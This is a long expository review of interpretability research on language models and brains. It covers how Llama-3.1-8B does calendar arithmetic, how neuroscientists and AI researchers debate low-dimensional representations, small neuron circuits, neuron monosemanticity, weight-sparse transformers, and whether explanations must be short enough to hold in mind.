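The circle of months in Llama-3.1-8B holds up against these objections because researchers have found it repeatedly and by several methods. The model could use it to answer "What month is six months after August?" with a simple rotation. August is the eighth of 12 months, so it lies at 240 degrees. Six months is half a turn, and 240 + 180 = 420 degrees, which is the same position as 60 degrees, or February. Small transformers trained only on clock-style addition do compute with circles.

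In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues found that Llama instead computes 6 + 8 = 14, as it would for an ordinary sum, and then converts 14 to February. They tested the model on months, weekdays, hours of the day and ordinary sums of numbers up to 100. On month questions that asked about 12 months or fewer, the model was correct 82% of the time, and most of its mistakes were on questions that ran past the end of the year.

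The researchers began by locating the step where the model combines the month with the number. They used distributed alignment search, a form of patching that learns which directions to patch. Suppose the model is answering "two months after April", and a few directions carry the starting month. Copying the values along those directions from "six months after October" should change the answer from June to December, which is two months after October. If the learned directions are the columns of a matrix R, the patch is

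new vector = old vector + R Rᵀ (donor vector − old vector)

Each patch leaves everything at right angles to the learned directions unchanged. The search adjusts R, but not the model's weights, until the patched model gives the expected answer as often as possible.

When the researchers patched the starting month at the last token using eight directions, the patch worked almost every time just before the neurons in layer 18. Just after those neurons, the success rate was about 80 percentage points lower, and patching the answer began to work instead. The model therefore seems to combine the two inputs in that layer. Separate searches for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums pointed to the same layer, even though ordinary sums have no cycle.

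If the model found the answer by rotating the month, a circle of months should be present where the rotation happens. The researchers trained probes to find this circle, using the top five principal components, as Engels and colleagues had done. They found it throughout the layers at the token that names the month. At the last token, they couldn't reliably find it until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the answer had appeared.

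This result is only suggestive, because a circle with little variance, like the direction w in the example above, could lie outside the top five components. The researchers therefore also patched between tasks.

### Patching between sums and months

When the researchers copied the answer's directions from "6+8=" into a month question, the model tended to answer "February". At layer 18, the patch gave the expected month about as often as the unpatched model answered month questions correctly. Patches into questions about weekdays and hours gave the expected answer at least 40% of the time. In the month questions, the model answered with a month instead of repeating 14, so the later layers must have converted the number.

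The best evidence against rotation comes from patching in the other direction, from month questions into ordinary sums. One month after August and 13 months after August are both September, so they occupy the same point on a circle of 12 months, but the corresponding sums are 9 and 21. When patched from questions like these, the model gave different numbers. A rotation around the month circle would have lost that difference.

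Overall, these patches produced the predicted sum in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14. The researchers suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds digit for months because the sums are always small. The patches never made the model answer a sum with the name of a month.

The addition account also helps explain the model's mistakes, which someone who believed the rotation account would have looked for in the wrong place. When activations from month questions that the model answered incorrectly, such as "twenty months after October", were patched into an ordinary sum, the model still produced the correct total (here 30) in 63% of cases. It had often added correctly and then failed to convert the total to a month.

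### Other circles and 28 neurons

The model does use circles to add, but their periods match the decimal system rather than the calendar. The researchers trained probes on ordinary sums to recover the sine and cosine of 2π × sum / T for different periods T. The probes worked for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. With period 10, each increase of 1 in the sum moves the point 36 degrees around the circle, so an increase of 10 brings it back to where it started.

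| Period | Sums with the same position as 14 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, … |
| 5 | 4, 9, 14, 19, 24, … |
| 10 | 4, 14, 24, 34, … |
| 20 | 14, 34, 54, … |

Several short periods together narrow down the sum, though no single one identifies it. Periods 2 and 5 together determine the last digit. For example, 4 is the only digit that is even and leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5.

The researchers then used these probes to change answers about months, weekdays and hours. For "four months after March", the sum is 7 and the answer is July. Moving the activation to the positions for 6 should change the answer to June, and these interventions generally worked. The probes had been trained only on ordinary sums, so this is good evidence that the tasks share a representation. However, the researchers had to make the new values ten times as large as the natural ones, which suggests that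 these features alone may not fully control the answer.

Finally, they looked for the neurons in layer 18 whose outputs point most strongly along the directions that carry the sum, and found 28, about 0.2% of the layer. Setting all 28 to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. When they kept these 28 and set the layer's other neurons to zero, accuracy was still 86%. Most of the lost accuracy was on sums of two large numbers, so they may have missed some neurons with long periods.

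The 28 neurons fall into groups by period. A neuron with period 10 responds the same way to 06:00 and 16:00, and each group writes its output onto the circle with its own period. Llama's neurons are gated, which means each one multiplies two weighted sums. In about 17 of the 28, one sum depends on the month or hour and the other on the number to be added, so a single neuron can combine the two inputs.

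Within each group, the neurons' outputs add as vectors, and their sum points to the answer. For "four hours after 18:00", the total is 22, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, so the sum for the period-5 group points to the position for 2. Two neurons handle whether the total is odd or even. When the researchers set only those two to zero, the model shifted some probability from the correct answer to its neighbours.

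### What remains of the month circle

The original plot was accurate. Its circle shows how the activations for different months are arranged, which is the structure of the representation. The claim that the model rotates is about the structure of the computation, meaning which values the model works out, in what order and by what rule. A model with a circular arrangement could be rotating, converting the month to a number and adding, or even looking up a memorized answer for each question.

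Moving a day around the input circle, as Engels and colleagues did, can't distinguish the three methods, because all three use the day in the question, so the answer would change under any of them. The patches between months and sums are more informative because rotation and ordinary addition would produce different results.

The month circle is still part of the explanation. At the input, it carries information about which month the question names, and it returns in the later layers once the model has an answer. A researcher who plotted only those two places would see a circle in each and could easily assume that the model rotates the point from one to the other. Something like rotation may happen on the shorter decimal circles, since adding 1 to the total always moves the point by the same angle.

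Feucht, Haklay and colleagues didn't work out how the later layers turn 14 into February. They tested only questions that count forwards. They also studied only one model, so Mistral 7B, which has similar circles, might use a different method.

### Does the simplicity belong to the brain or to the task?

Neuroscientists similarly disagree about what their low-dimensional pictures describe. In many experiments, a few principal components account for most of the variance in the activity of a hundred or more neurons. The brain area might work in only a few dimensions, or the experimental task might have been too simple to reveal more.

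Gao and Ganguli (2015) formalized the second possibility as a theorem in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*. Their measure, neuronal task complexity, is roughly the number of clearly different patterns of activity that could appear during an experiment. Suppose a monkey reaches in various directions, and its brain activity changes appreciably only when the direction changes by 90 degrees or 100 milliseconds pass. If each reach lasts 600 milliseconds, the experiment can produce about 4 × 6 = 24 different patterns. The activity, averaged over repeated reaches, then can't have many more than 24 dimensions, whether researchers record from 100 cells or a million.

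Gao and Ganguli report that this limit explained the low dimensionality of recordings from monkeys reaching in eight directions. They advise neuroscientists to design more complex tasks, because recording more cells during a simple task would not reveal more dimensions.

*Cortical population activity within a preserved neural manifold underlies multiple motor behaviors* (Gallego, Perich and colleagues, 2018) presents the best case for the other side. The researchers recorded 45 to 91 units (one or more cells each) at a time from the motor cortex of monkeys doing several wrist and grasping tasks. Twelve dimensions accounted for about 73% of the variance in each task. The dimensions found for one task captured 83% as much of another task's variance as that task's own dimensions did, even though individual cells behaved quite differently in the two tasks. If each task had produced its own low-dimensional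 pattern, there would be little reason to expect the patterns to match, so the researchers attribute them to how the cells are connected.

But their tasks may have been too similar. In *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills*, Amematsro, Trautmann and colleagues (2025) trained two monkeys to push on a fixed handle to control the height of a Pac-Man icon. The monkeys only pushed forwards, but they had to follow about a dozen patterns of force, some slow and some fast. It took more than 75 components to account for 90% of the variance in motor cortex activity, compared with four for muscle activity. Motor cortex activity during different kinds of force pattern shared only about half its dimensions on average.

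The numbers 12 and 75 aren't directly comparable, since one accounts for 73% of the variance and the other for 90%. Gallego and colleagues also couldn't have found more than 75 dimensions in most of their recordings, because they had only about 66 units on average. Amematsro and colleagues had 1,257 cells from one monkey and 864 from the other. Their result shows that a physically simple movement can involve high-dimensional activity. It doesn't contradict Gao and Ganguli's theorem, which only sets an upper limit and counts changes over time as well as different movements. *Motor Cortical Computations Underlying Natural Dexterous Movement in Freely Flying Bats* reports activity with several times as many dimensions as earlier studies found in constrained laboratory tasks.

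The task is easier to vary in studies of the visual system, because researchers can show an animal thousands of different images. Stringer and colleagues did this with mice in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2019) and found that the variance of the *n*th principal component was proportional to 1/*n*, a much slower decline than the 1/*n*² of a random walk. If this held exactly over 2,800 components, one for each image in their large set, the first two components would hold less than 18% of the variance, and it would take about 510 to reach 80%. The pattern persisted when the researchers removed the images' own statistical regularities, so it didn't just reflect the images.

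Later studies disagree about how high the dimensionality is. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025) uses different methods to separate signal from noise and reports that the later components shrink faster than 1/n, which makes the activity substantially lower-dimensional. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner, 2025) reports a steady decline across nearly four orders of magnitude in human brain scans, and argues that cutting it off anywhere loses information about the images. However, scans measure large groups of cells, so they can't settle what individual cells do in mice.

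Fadanni and colleagues reanalysed the mouse data with a method that allows for curved shapes, and their results strongly support a high-dimensional response to the large set of images. They also trained artificial networks with 256 recurrent units on 20 simple tasks, such as pointing towards a remembered stimulus. They consistently found few dimensions in these networks, which they attribute to the structure of the tasks.

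The choice of task also limits what plots of language models can show. The average activations for seven weekdays can span at most six dimensions, and those for 12 months at most 11, however many units the layer has. A study that used only month questions could not have compared the model's totals of 9 and 21 with ordinary sums, because both totals give September as the answer.

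## When are a few neurons enough?

Llama-3.1-8B kept most of its accuracy on sums when researchers left it only 28 neurons in one layer. In 2026 several groups looked for other behaviours that depend on so few neurons. Like the early single-unit work, they studied neurons, but most chose them by their effect on the model's output rather than by how easy they were to describe.

### Two scores for a circuit

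A small circuit can fail to explain a behaviour because its neurons aren't enough to produce it, or because the rest of the network can produce it without them. Arora and colleagues score circuits on both criteria.

Their main task is subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", a model should prefer "are" to "is". The researchers measure this preference, m, by subtracting the model's score for "is" from its score for "are", using the scores (logits) that the model computes before converting them to probabilities. They then set some neurons to their average values and measure m again:

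- m(M) is the preference of the intact model.
- m(∅) is the preference with every neuron at its average.
- m(C) is the preference with only the circuit working normally.
- m(rest) is the preference with everything except the circuit working normally.

Averaged over the test sentences, these give two scores:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(rest) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

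Suppose the four preferences are 5, 1, 4.6 and 1.4, in the order listed. Faithfulness is then 3.6/4 = 0.9, and completeness is 0.4/4 = 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. The name "completeness" is confusing, because a lower number means the circuit leaves less out.

Both scores are necessary because a network can have redundant units. If three units each detect cats and any one of them is enough to produce the answer "cat", a single unit is a faithful circuit but not a complete one, because the other two still produce the answer when it is removed.

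### Agreement from 200 neurons

Arora and colleagues used four sentence patterns, some with a distracting noun between the subject and verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each pattern, they used 300 pairs of sentences to find a circuit in Llama 3.1 8B, then tested the circuit on 40 new pairs. The sentences in each pair differed in whether the subject was singular or plural.

Earlier comparisons with sparse autoencoders had built their "neuron" circuits from the coordinates of each layer's output. Arora and colleagues first switched to the values of the neurons themselves. Each layer of this model has 14,336 neurons. Each neuron multiplies its value by its own fixed vector of 4,096 weights, and the layer's output is the sum of these vectors, so one active neuron can change thousands of output coordinates. Using the neurons' own values made the circuits about 100 times smaller.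 Much of the apparent advantage of autoencoders had come from comparing them with output coordinates rather than neurons.

The second change was a better way to pick neurons. The model has about 459,000 neurons, each with a separate value at every token, so removing them one at a time would take far too many runs. Researchers instead calculate gradients for all neurons at once. A neuron's gradient shows how much m would change if the neuron's value changed slightly. They multiply it by the difference between the neuron's values in the singular and plural sentences to estimate its effect on m. This estimate is inaccurate when the effect isn't linear. A common remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient at several points between the two values.

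Arora and colleagues used RelP, a method that makes the model linear around one particular sentence by holding some of its quantities fixed, such as the attention weights. Gated neurons still multiply two numbers, and the usual calculation counts their product twice. If the numbers are 2 and 3, it credits each with the full product of 6. RelP halves each credit to 3, so the two add up to 6. It needs one backward pass through the model, compared with ten for their version of integrated gradients. The researchers used the simplified model only to choose neurons, and tested the resulting circuits in the original model.

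With both changes, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on this task. Circuits made of entries from an autoencoder's learned dictionary had to be at least as large to reach the same scores, even though they could include the autoencoder's reconstruction error as a component.

The 200 neurons account for the choice between "are" and "is", but not for how the model predicts that a verb comes next. The other neurons stayed at their averages over similar sentences, so they still supplied whatever those sentences have in common, and attention still moved information between tokens.

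A list of neurons also doesn't explain how they work together. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, the researchers had to select about 100,000 connections between them to pass 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

They tried a harder question with the chat version of the model: "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their method selected 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model answer with the capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, rescaling a single neuron in the capital group was enough to switch the top answer from the capital to the state. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons partly because they were easy to describe, and the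 other 234 also influenced the answer, so the six groups cover only part of the circuit.

### Groups that recur across ten million prompts

Researchers chose to study agreement and state capitals because both seemed likely to have a clear mechanism. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for groups of neurons that kept appearing together, without choosing the behaviors in advance. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts, mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text.

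For each prompt, they scored every neuron at the last token by

|h × ∂ log p / ∂h|

where h is the neuron's value and p is the probability of the model's favourite next token. This estimates how much the neuron affects that prediction. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers, then linked two neurons if both appeared in these lists for the same prompts far more often than their individual frequencies would predict. A standard algorithm divided the resulting network of links into groups. The researchers repeated the division at six levels of detail and kept groups of up to 128 neurons.

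So far, the groups were only correlations. Shilov and colleagues then tested them on another ten million prompts by setting neurons to zero. They measured each change with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares the model's probabilities before and after:

divergence = Σ p(word) × ln(p(word) / q(word))

Here p is the original probability of each possible next token and q is the new one. If the model was originally certain of one token, a divergence of 0.2 means that token's probability has fallen to 82%, and 0.7 means it has fallen to 50%.

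A group had to pass three tests within the same set of layers:

- Removing the group must produce a divergence of at least 0.7, so the group is necessary.
- Keeping the group and removing the other neurons in those layers must produce a divergence of at most 0.2, so the group is sufficient there.
- Removing the group and the other neurons together must produce a divergence of at least 0.7. Otherwise the layers don't matter for this prompt, and almost any group would look sufficient.

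The researchers exempted 17 "always on" neurons from removal. Each was among the most influential neurons for more than a fifth of prompts.

### Six neurons for the word after "an"

One group of six neurons handles the English rule that the word after "an" starts with a vowel sound. Each neuron is in a different layer, between layer 2 and layer 14. Given "Diagnostic services play an", the model predicts "essential", but without these neurons it predicts "crucial".

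The full group is very specific. Of the 20,339 prompts on which it passed the tests, 99.7% ended in the article "an". To measure how often the model relies on the six neurons when the rule applies, Shilov and colleagues also drew 8,000 prompts ending in "an" without first checking whether the group passed on them.

| Change within the six layers | Median divergence | Average change in the top word's probability |
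|---|---|---|
| Remove the six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| Remove everything except four always-on neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| Keep only the six neurons and the four always-on ones | 0.053 | 0.08 |

The top word's probability was 0.57 on average before any change, so the prediction usually failed when the six neurons were removed. Removing six random neurons had almost no effect. Keeping only the six worked nearly as well as keeping all 86,016 neurons in those layers. The four always-on neurons can't be responsible for this, because the prediction also failed when only they were kept.

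Removing the six neurons did more damage than removing nearly everything in their layers. Perhaps the other neurons in those layers favour words that suit the topic, such as "crucial", and the six normally outweigh them when the grammar requires it. For a few prompts, the model didn't need the six at all. It could still predict "example" after "to give you an", presumably because the phrase is so common.

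To see how the six neurons work together, the researchers ran 100 prompts with each of the 64 combinations of keeping or removing them. In every run, they set the other neurons in the six layers to zero, except the always-on ones.

| Members of the group still working | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
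| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

On its own, the neuron in layer 14 produces most of the group's effect, but removing it while the other five are present changes that effect very little. Removing neurons one at a time, as many early ablation studies did, would have made all six look unimportant.

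Other groups have much less redundancy. In a seven-neuron group that copies names from earlier in the text, such as a file name, removing one neuron raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Researchers therefore can't assume that all groups work by voting or that none do.

### What 10.3% coverage means

Shilov and colleagues found thousands of groups. For 10.3% of the held-out prompts, at least one group passed all three tests in at least one layer. For these prompts, a small group can stand in for the neurons of at least one layer that matters while the rest of the model runs normally. This doesn't mean that small groups explain 10.3% of the model's predictions from beginning to end.

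Explanations that span more layers are less common. A single group of neurons passed in four or more layers at once for 8.7% of prompts, and in twelve or more for 3.3%. Many of the successful groups are much smaller than the limit of 128 neurons. With a limit of 16, a group still passed in at least one layer for about 6.7% of prompts.

Some groups would pass by luck, so the researchers made a baseline by shuffling neurons between groups, keeping each group's size and layers and the number of times each neuron appeared. In a smaller run with one million prompts, the real groups covered 9.94% of prompts and the shuffled ones covered 2.91%. Shuffled groups can probably pass because one powerful neuron is sometimes enough to account for a single layer. This baseline is for at least one layer, so it isn't the chance level for the 3.3% figure, which is for twelve layers. Shuffled groups can't do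 better on that stricter test, and they probably do much worse.

Nor do the other 89.7% of prompts show that neurons are the wrong units there. The method could miss a small group for several reasons:

- The ten million prompts may contain too few examples of the behaviour.
- The gradient may fail to pick out the right neurons.
- At each level of detail, the algorithm puts every neuron in only one group, although a neuron may belong to several.
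- The researchers scored and removed neurons only at the last token. In "2+5=", neurons that read the 2 and the 5 do their work earlier.

Changing only the scoring rule can greatly affect coverage. Ranking neurons by the gradient without their values reduced it from 9.94% to 6.31%. Adjusting the level of detail more finely would help much less, since using 14 levels instead of six raised coverage only from 10.28% to 10.37%.

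Some of the remaining prompts may need many neurons. The experiment can't distinguish them from prompts where the search failed, so small groups may explain more than 10.3%, but the result gives no reason to expect them to explain everything.

### Were neurons readable all along?

Shilov and colleagues work mainly at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and two other Goodfire publications make a broader claim. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence for polysemantic neurons. Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, had helped to gather that evidence, and calls the new essay a working hypothesis.

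If superposition is why a neuron responds to several concepts, the mixture is largely arbitrary. Cammarata instead proposes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron first detects one thing and then extends to related things. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it combined unrelated things.

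Cammarata also returned to InceptionV1, the image network that supplied the best-known examples. *Zoom In* had shown a car feature spreading into several dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later use. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary, Cammarata also now thinks that the unit that responds to cats and cars detects a V shape that both have.

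The strongest part of this argument is an experiment by Cammarata. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had been easy to interpret. Cammarata trained versions with newer architectural features but the same size and training data, and found 99 to 100% of those neurons easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions that differed in size by up to 300 times. Superposition predicts that neurons in smaller networks should combine more unrelated things. Instead, they covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. This suggests that a shortage of neurons didn't cause the confusing ones in InceptionV1.

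For language models, Cammarata gives preliminary figures from Qwen3-32B, whose neurons can take strongly positive or strongly negative values. Cammarata calls these the neuron's two poles. About 90% of poles have one main job, around 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Counting poles instead of neurons makes the neurons look more specialized, because a neuron with two unrelated jobs, one for each sign, counts as two poles with one job each. The figures also depend on how many weak activations an observer includes and on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges.

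People judging whether a neuron's responses are related may also invent links. Someone who already knows that one neuron responds to "diy" and "do it yourself" can easily see the connection, but people can also find one between cats and cars, which do share some shapes. Researchers could check for this by showing judges the real sets of responses mixed with sets assembled from different neurons' responses, and comparing how often they find a common theme in each.

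*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides the neurons in each layer into blocks called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' values to zero at every token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also traced what drives each neuron and what uses its output. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the others, though the researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

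AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron. A second model used the descriptions to tell text that activates a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. For strong activations, replacing the neuron's values with ones predicted from its description undid 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. The descriptions also helped the model write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

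The first test is fairly easy, since random text seldom mentions, say, Colorado. The second is much harder, because a vague description wouldn't predict the neuron's value at each token. But the second test covers only strong activations. This limit matters less if strong activations have most of the neuron's influence, as Tigges and colleagues found in this model. But in ResNet-50, the 10% of images that activated a unit most strongly accounted for only about a third of its effects.

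### Readable neurons can still be numerous

Even if every neuron has a clear meaning, a prediction may depend on a huge number of them. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep at each token to prevent their loss from rising by more than 2.9%, the figure from Tigges and colleagues. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so it needed about 286,000, compared with about 14,000 in the smallest. The number needed also rose with size in the three other families of dense models.

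The contrast with the 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement is partly due to differences in what was measured and how neurons were chosen. Arora and colleagues wanted to preserve one choice between two words, and picked neurons by their effect on that choice. The loss depends on everything a model predicts in running text, and inneratom-ai kept the neurons with the strongest activations, which aren't always the most influential. A better selection rule might need far fewer neurons. But an explanation with close to 286,000 parts would be too long for anyone to read, even if each part were clear.

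*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) studies what neurons add to a model's output. Each neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector, whatever activated it, so unrelated inputs can have the same effect. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the answer to a factual question is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is John the Gospel writer. This neuron would look polysemantic to someone who saw only its inputs. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases.

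They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could interpret them, but looking at only a few would not have explained the answer.

A small selection of neurons can still be useful for practical tasks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used selected neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering a model's behaviour, they worked about as well as trained methods.

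International Business Times UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disputes the broader Goodfire claim. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Hilton's estimate could be right even if 90% of neurons have a clear function, because knowing what individual neurons do is different from knowing how they together produce a particular answer.

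Models may still use superposition for rarer concepts. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes small artificial networks that give common, important features their own neurons and store rarer ones in superposition. Shilov and colleagues' results would fit this pattern, because common behaviours, such as the choice of word after "an", are the easiest for their method to find. Better evidence against superposition would have to come from concepts that a model seldom uses.

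### Models trained to be sparse

Researchers can also train a network to have fewer parts. In a weight-sparse transformer, training forces most weights to be exactly zero, so each neuron has few connections. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether each remaining weight can be interpreted on its own. They used a sparse model by Gao and colleagues, trained on Python code with about 99% of its weights at zero, and another by Drori, trained on simple stories with about 98% at zero.

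The researchers set each sampled weight to zero in turn and found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then proposed rules for when the weight matters, such as "the token is a number between 200 and 299". To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it didn't.

Suppose removing a weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.010. Restoring it only where the rule applies reduces the rise to 0.002, recovering 80% of the effect. Restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply reduces the rise to 0.009, recovering 10%. The rule's score is the smaller of 0.8 and 0.9 (1 − 0.1), so it passes the threshold of 0.75. A rule that applies to more than half of the text fails automatically. These two comparisons are roughly equivalent to the tests of sufficiency and necessity for a group of neurons, but applied to one weight.

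| Model | Share of non-zero weights that passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 15% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 0.4% |

The two models trained on stories give the fairest comparison, because they have the same architecture and training text. The sparse model had about six times the dense model's share of interpretable weights, but about 90% of its non-zero weights still had no short rule that passed reliably. The low shares in dense models don't show that their neurons are hard to interpret, because each weight is one of thousands that feed a neuron, and its effect can be tiny even if the neuron has an obvious meaning.

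Sparse training makes models perform worse. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say the model trained on code retains only "some language modeling capability". Drori's model recovers some of the performance lost to full sparsity by adding an ordinary dense output stage to a sparse core. Designers may be able to make neurons clearer with less loss of performance. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim cite earlier work in which a different activation function increased the share of neurons that respond to one concept without making the model worse. Cammarata likewise made InceptionV1 easier to read with architectural changes designed to help deep layers learn. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated neurons and mixtures of experts may already be making language models sparser, but they haven't tested this explanation.

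### Choosing neurons by their effects

Leavitt and Morcos objected to researchers finding an easily described unit and assuming that the network relied on it. The work on neuron groups mostly supports that objection. When Shilov and colleagues chose the most strongly activated neurons instead of the most influential ones, the groups covered only 2.5 to 2.7% of prompts, slightly less than shuffled groups did. Strongly activated neurons stand out to someone looking for a label, but strong activation was a poor guide to which neurons work together to produce an answer.

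The case against neurons themselves has changed. The experiments on agreement and on "an" show that a small set of neurons can control a behaviour, and these tests could have failed. In each case, though, the explanation is a group of neurons with a measured effect, and a label for a single neuron could not replace it. A description of only the neuron in layer 14 would have missed the five others that make it dispensable.

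The behaviours are also mostly narrow. Shilov and colleagues had a language model classify 5,281 groups, and the largest class, 42.3% of the groups, completes common phrases such as "each other". Retrieval and computation, which includes arithmetic and recalling facts, made up 3.7% of the groups and 2.9% of the prompts that the classified groups covered. The researchers speculate that a network benefits from dedicating neurons to frequent tasks with exact answers, such as closing a bracket, because this reduces interference from its other tasks. They haven't tested this, and their method also finds frequent behaviours more easily.

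The shuffled baseline shows that the groupings are meaningful, but not that neurons are the best things to group, because the shuffled groups are also made of neurons. Researchers could run the same search on random directions and on autoencoder entries, with the same limit of 128 and the same three tests. Arora and colleagues made this kind of comparison for subject-verb agreement, and neurons did as well as autoencoder entries. Without a similar comparison for ordinary text, it is hard to say whether 10.3% is a good result for neurons or one that many other sets of directions would match.

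## Must an explanation be small enough to hold in mind?

Even if every neuron in a network had a clear meaning, a list of their meanings would be far too long to read. Researchers disagree about whether people must always lose detail to understand a network, or whether they lose so much only because they expect to understand an explanation quickly.

### Why some loss may be unavoidable

Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) sets the strictest standard, which it calls simulatability. A person should be able to take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) puts the limit for a normal person at a linear regression with two variables, or a decision tree with two levels of questions and four possible outcomes.

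"Reasonable" is vague, but Lipton argues that human limits keep disagreement about it within a few orders of magnitude. Llama 3.1 8B uses about eight billion weights for each token. Someone who did one multiplication per second without stopping would need about 250 years to predict a single token, and might still not know why the model chose it.

Other researchers apply the word "simulatability" to explanations instead of models. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) defines it as how well people can predict a model's outputs from an explanation of the model. A printout of all eight billion weights, for example, would be a faithful explanation with low simulatability, because people couldn't use it to predict the outputs.

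Offert (2017), in *I know it when I see it*, argues more narrowly that people understand a model intuitively only if they can visualize it, and that nothing in the physical world corresponds to a space with thousands of dimensions. Someone therefore has to translate the activations into a form people can visualize, usually in three dimensions or fewer. Offert calls this translation a "pre-interpretation" because it shapes what viewers can see before they start interpreting.

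Offert acknowledges a theorem by Johnson and Lindenstrauss that limits how much such a reduction distorts the distances between points. But the theorem is little help with plots, which have only two or three dimensions. A standard version needs about 330 dimensions to guarantee that the squared distances among any 1,000 points change by no more than 50%. Offert advises showing many images of a network's internal state instead of a single one.

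In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that any short explanation of an advanced model could be enough. The model's weights take up terabytes, while people want an explanation that fits in short-term memory, perhaps a paragraph or less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could describe everything the model does, engineers could probably replace the model with something far smaller. Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that compression loses edge cases, the unusual situations that no simple rule covers, and that risks often arise in those situations.

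The argument about size is convincing for a complete description of a model, but weaker for a description of one behaviour. Six neurons largely determine how Llama-3.1-8B follows the rule for words after "an", and a researcher can describe them in a paragraph without implying that the rest of the model is equally simple. The argument about edge cases still applies, because the model could predict "example" after "to give you an" without those six neurons. Hendrycks and Hiscott still recommend looking for simple explanations, but in patterns across many neurons, as meteorologists study weather systems instead of molecules.

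### Long explanations with readable parts

One reply is that an explanation can be long if people can understand each part, as programmers do with large programs. Lipton calls this decomposability and treats it as a separate kind of transparency, in which every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning.

Lipton also distinguishes a model's total size from the work needed for one prediction. A balanced decision tree with about a million possible outcomes is too big to remember, but each prediction takes only 20 yes-or-no questions, so a person could check any prediction without knowing the whole tree. Dense language models can't make a prediction in so few steps. After inneratom-ai removed the unneeded neurons at each token from the largest Gemma 3 model, about 286,000 were left.

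The meaning of a part can also depend on the other parts. Lipton gives the example of a linear model of flu risk, where the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune problems. If people at high risk are more likely to get vaccinated, a model that leaves out age may associate vaccination with more flu. "Vaccination goes with higher risk" would then be an accurate label for that weight, but anyone who read only the label would probably conclude, wrongly, that vaccination raises the risk of flu.

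*An ambitious vision for interpretability*, by Leo Gao, defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks. A commenter raised the same difficulty, replying that no person can hold all the detail that a model takes from the world. A person who looks up only the parts relevant to one question must still show that nothing else in the network changes the answer. A computer can do some of that checking. Shilov and colleagues, for example, removed the neurons outside a group and measured the effect, which let them test whether those neurons mattered without having to understand them.

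### Describing what nobody can picture

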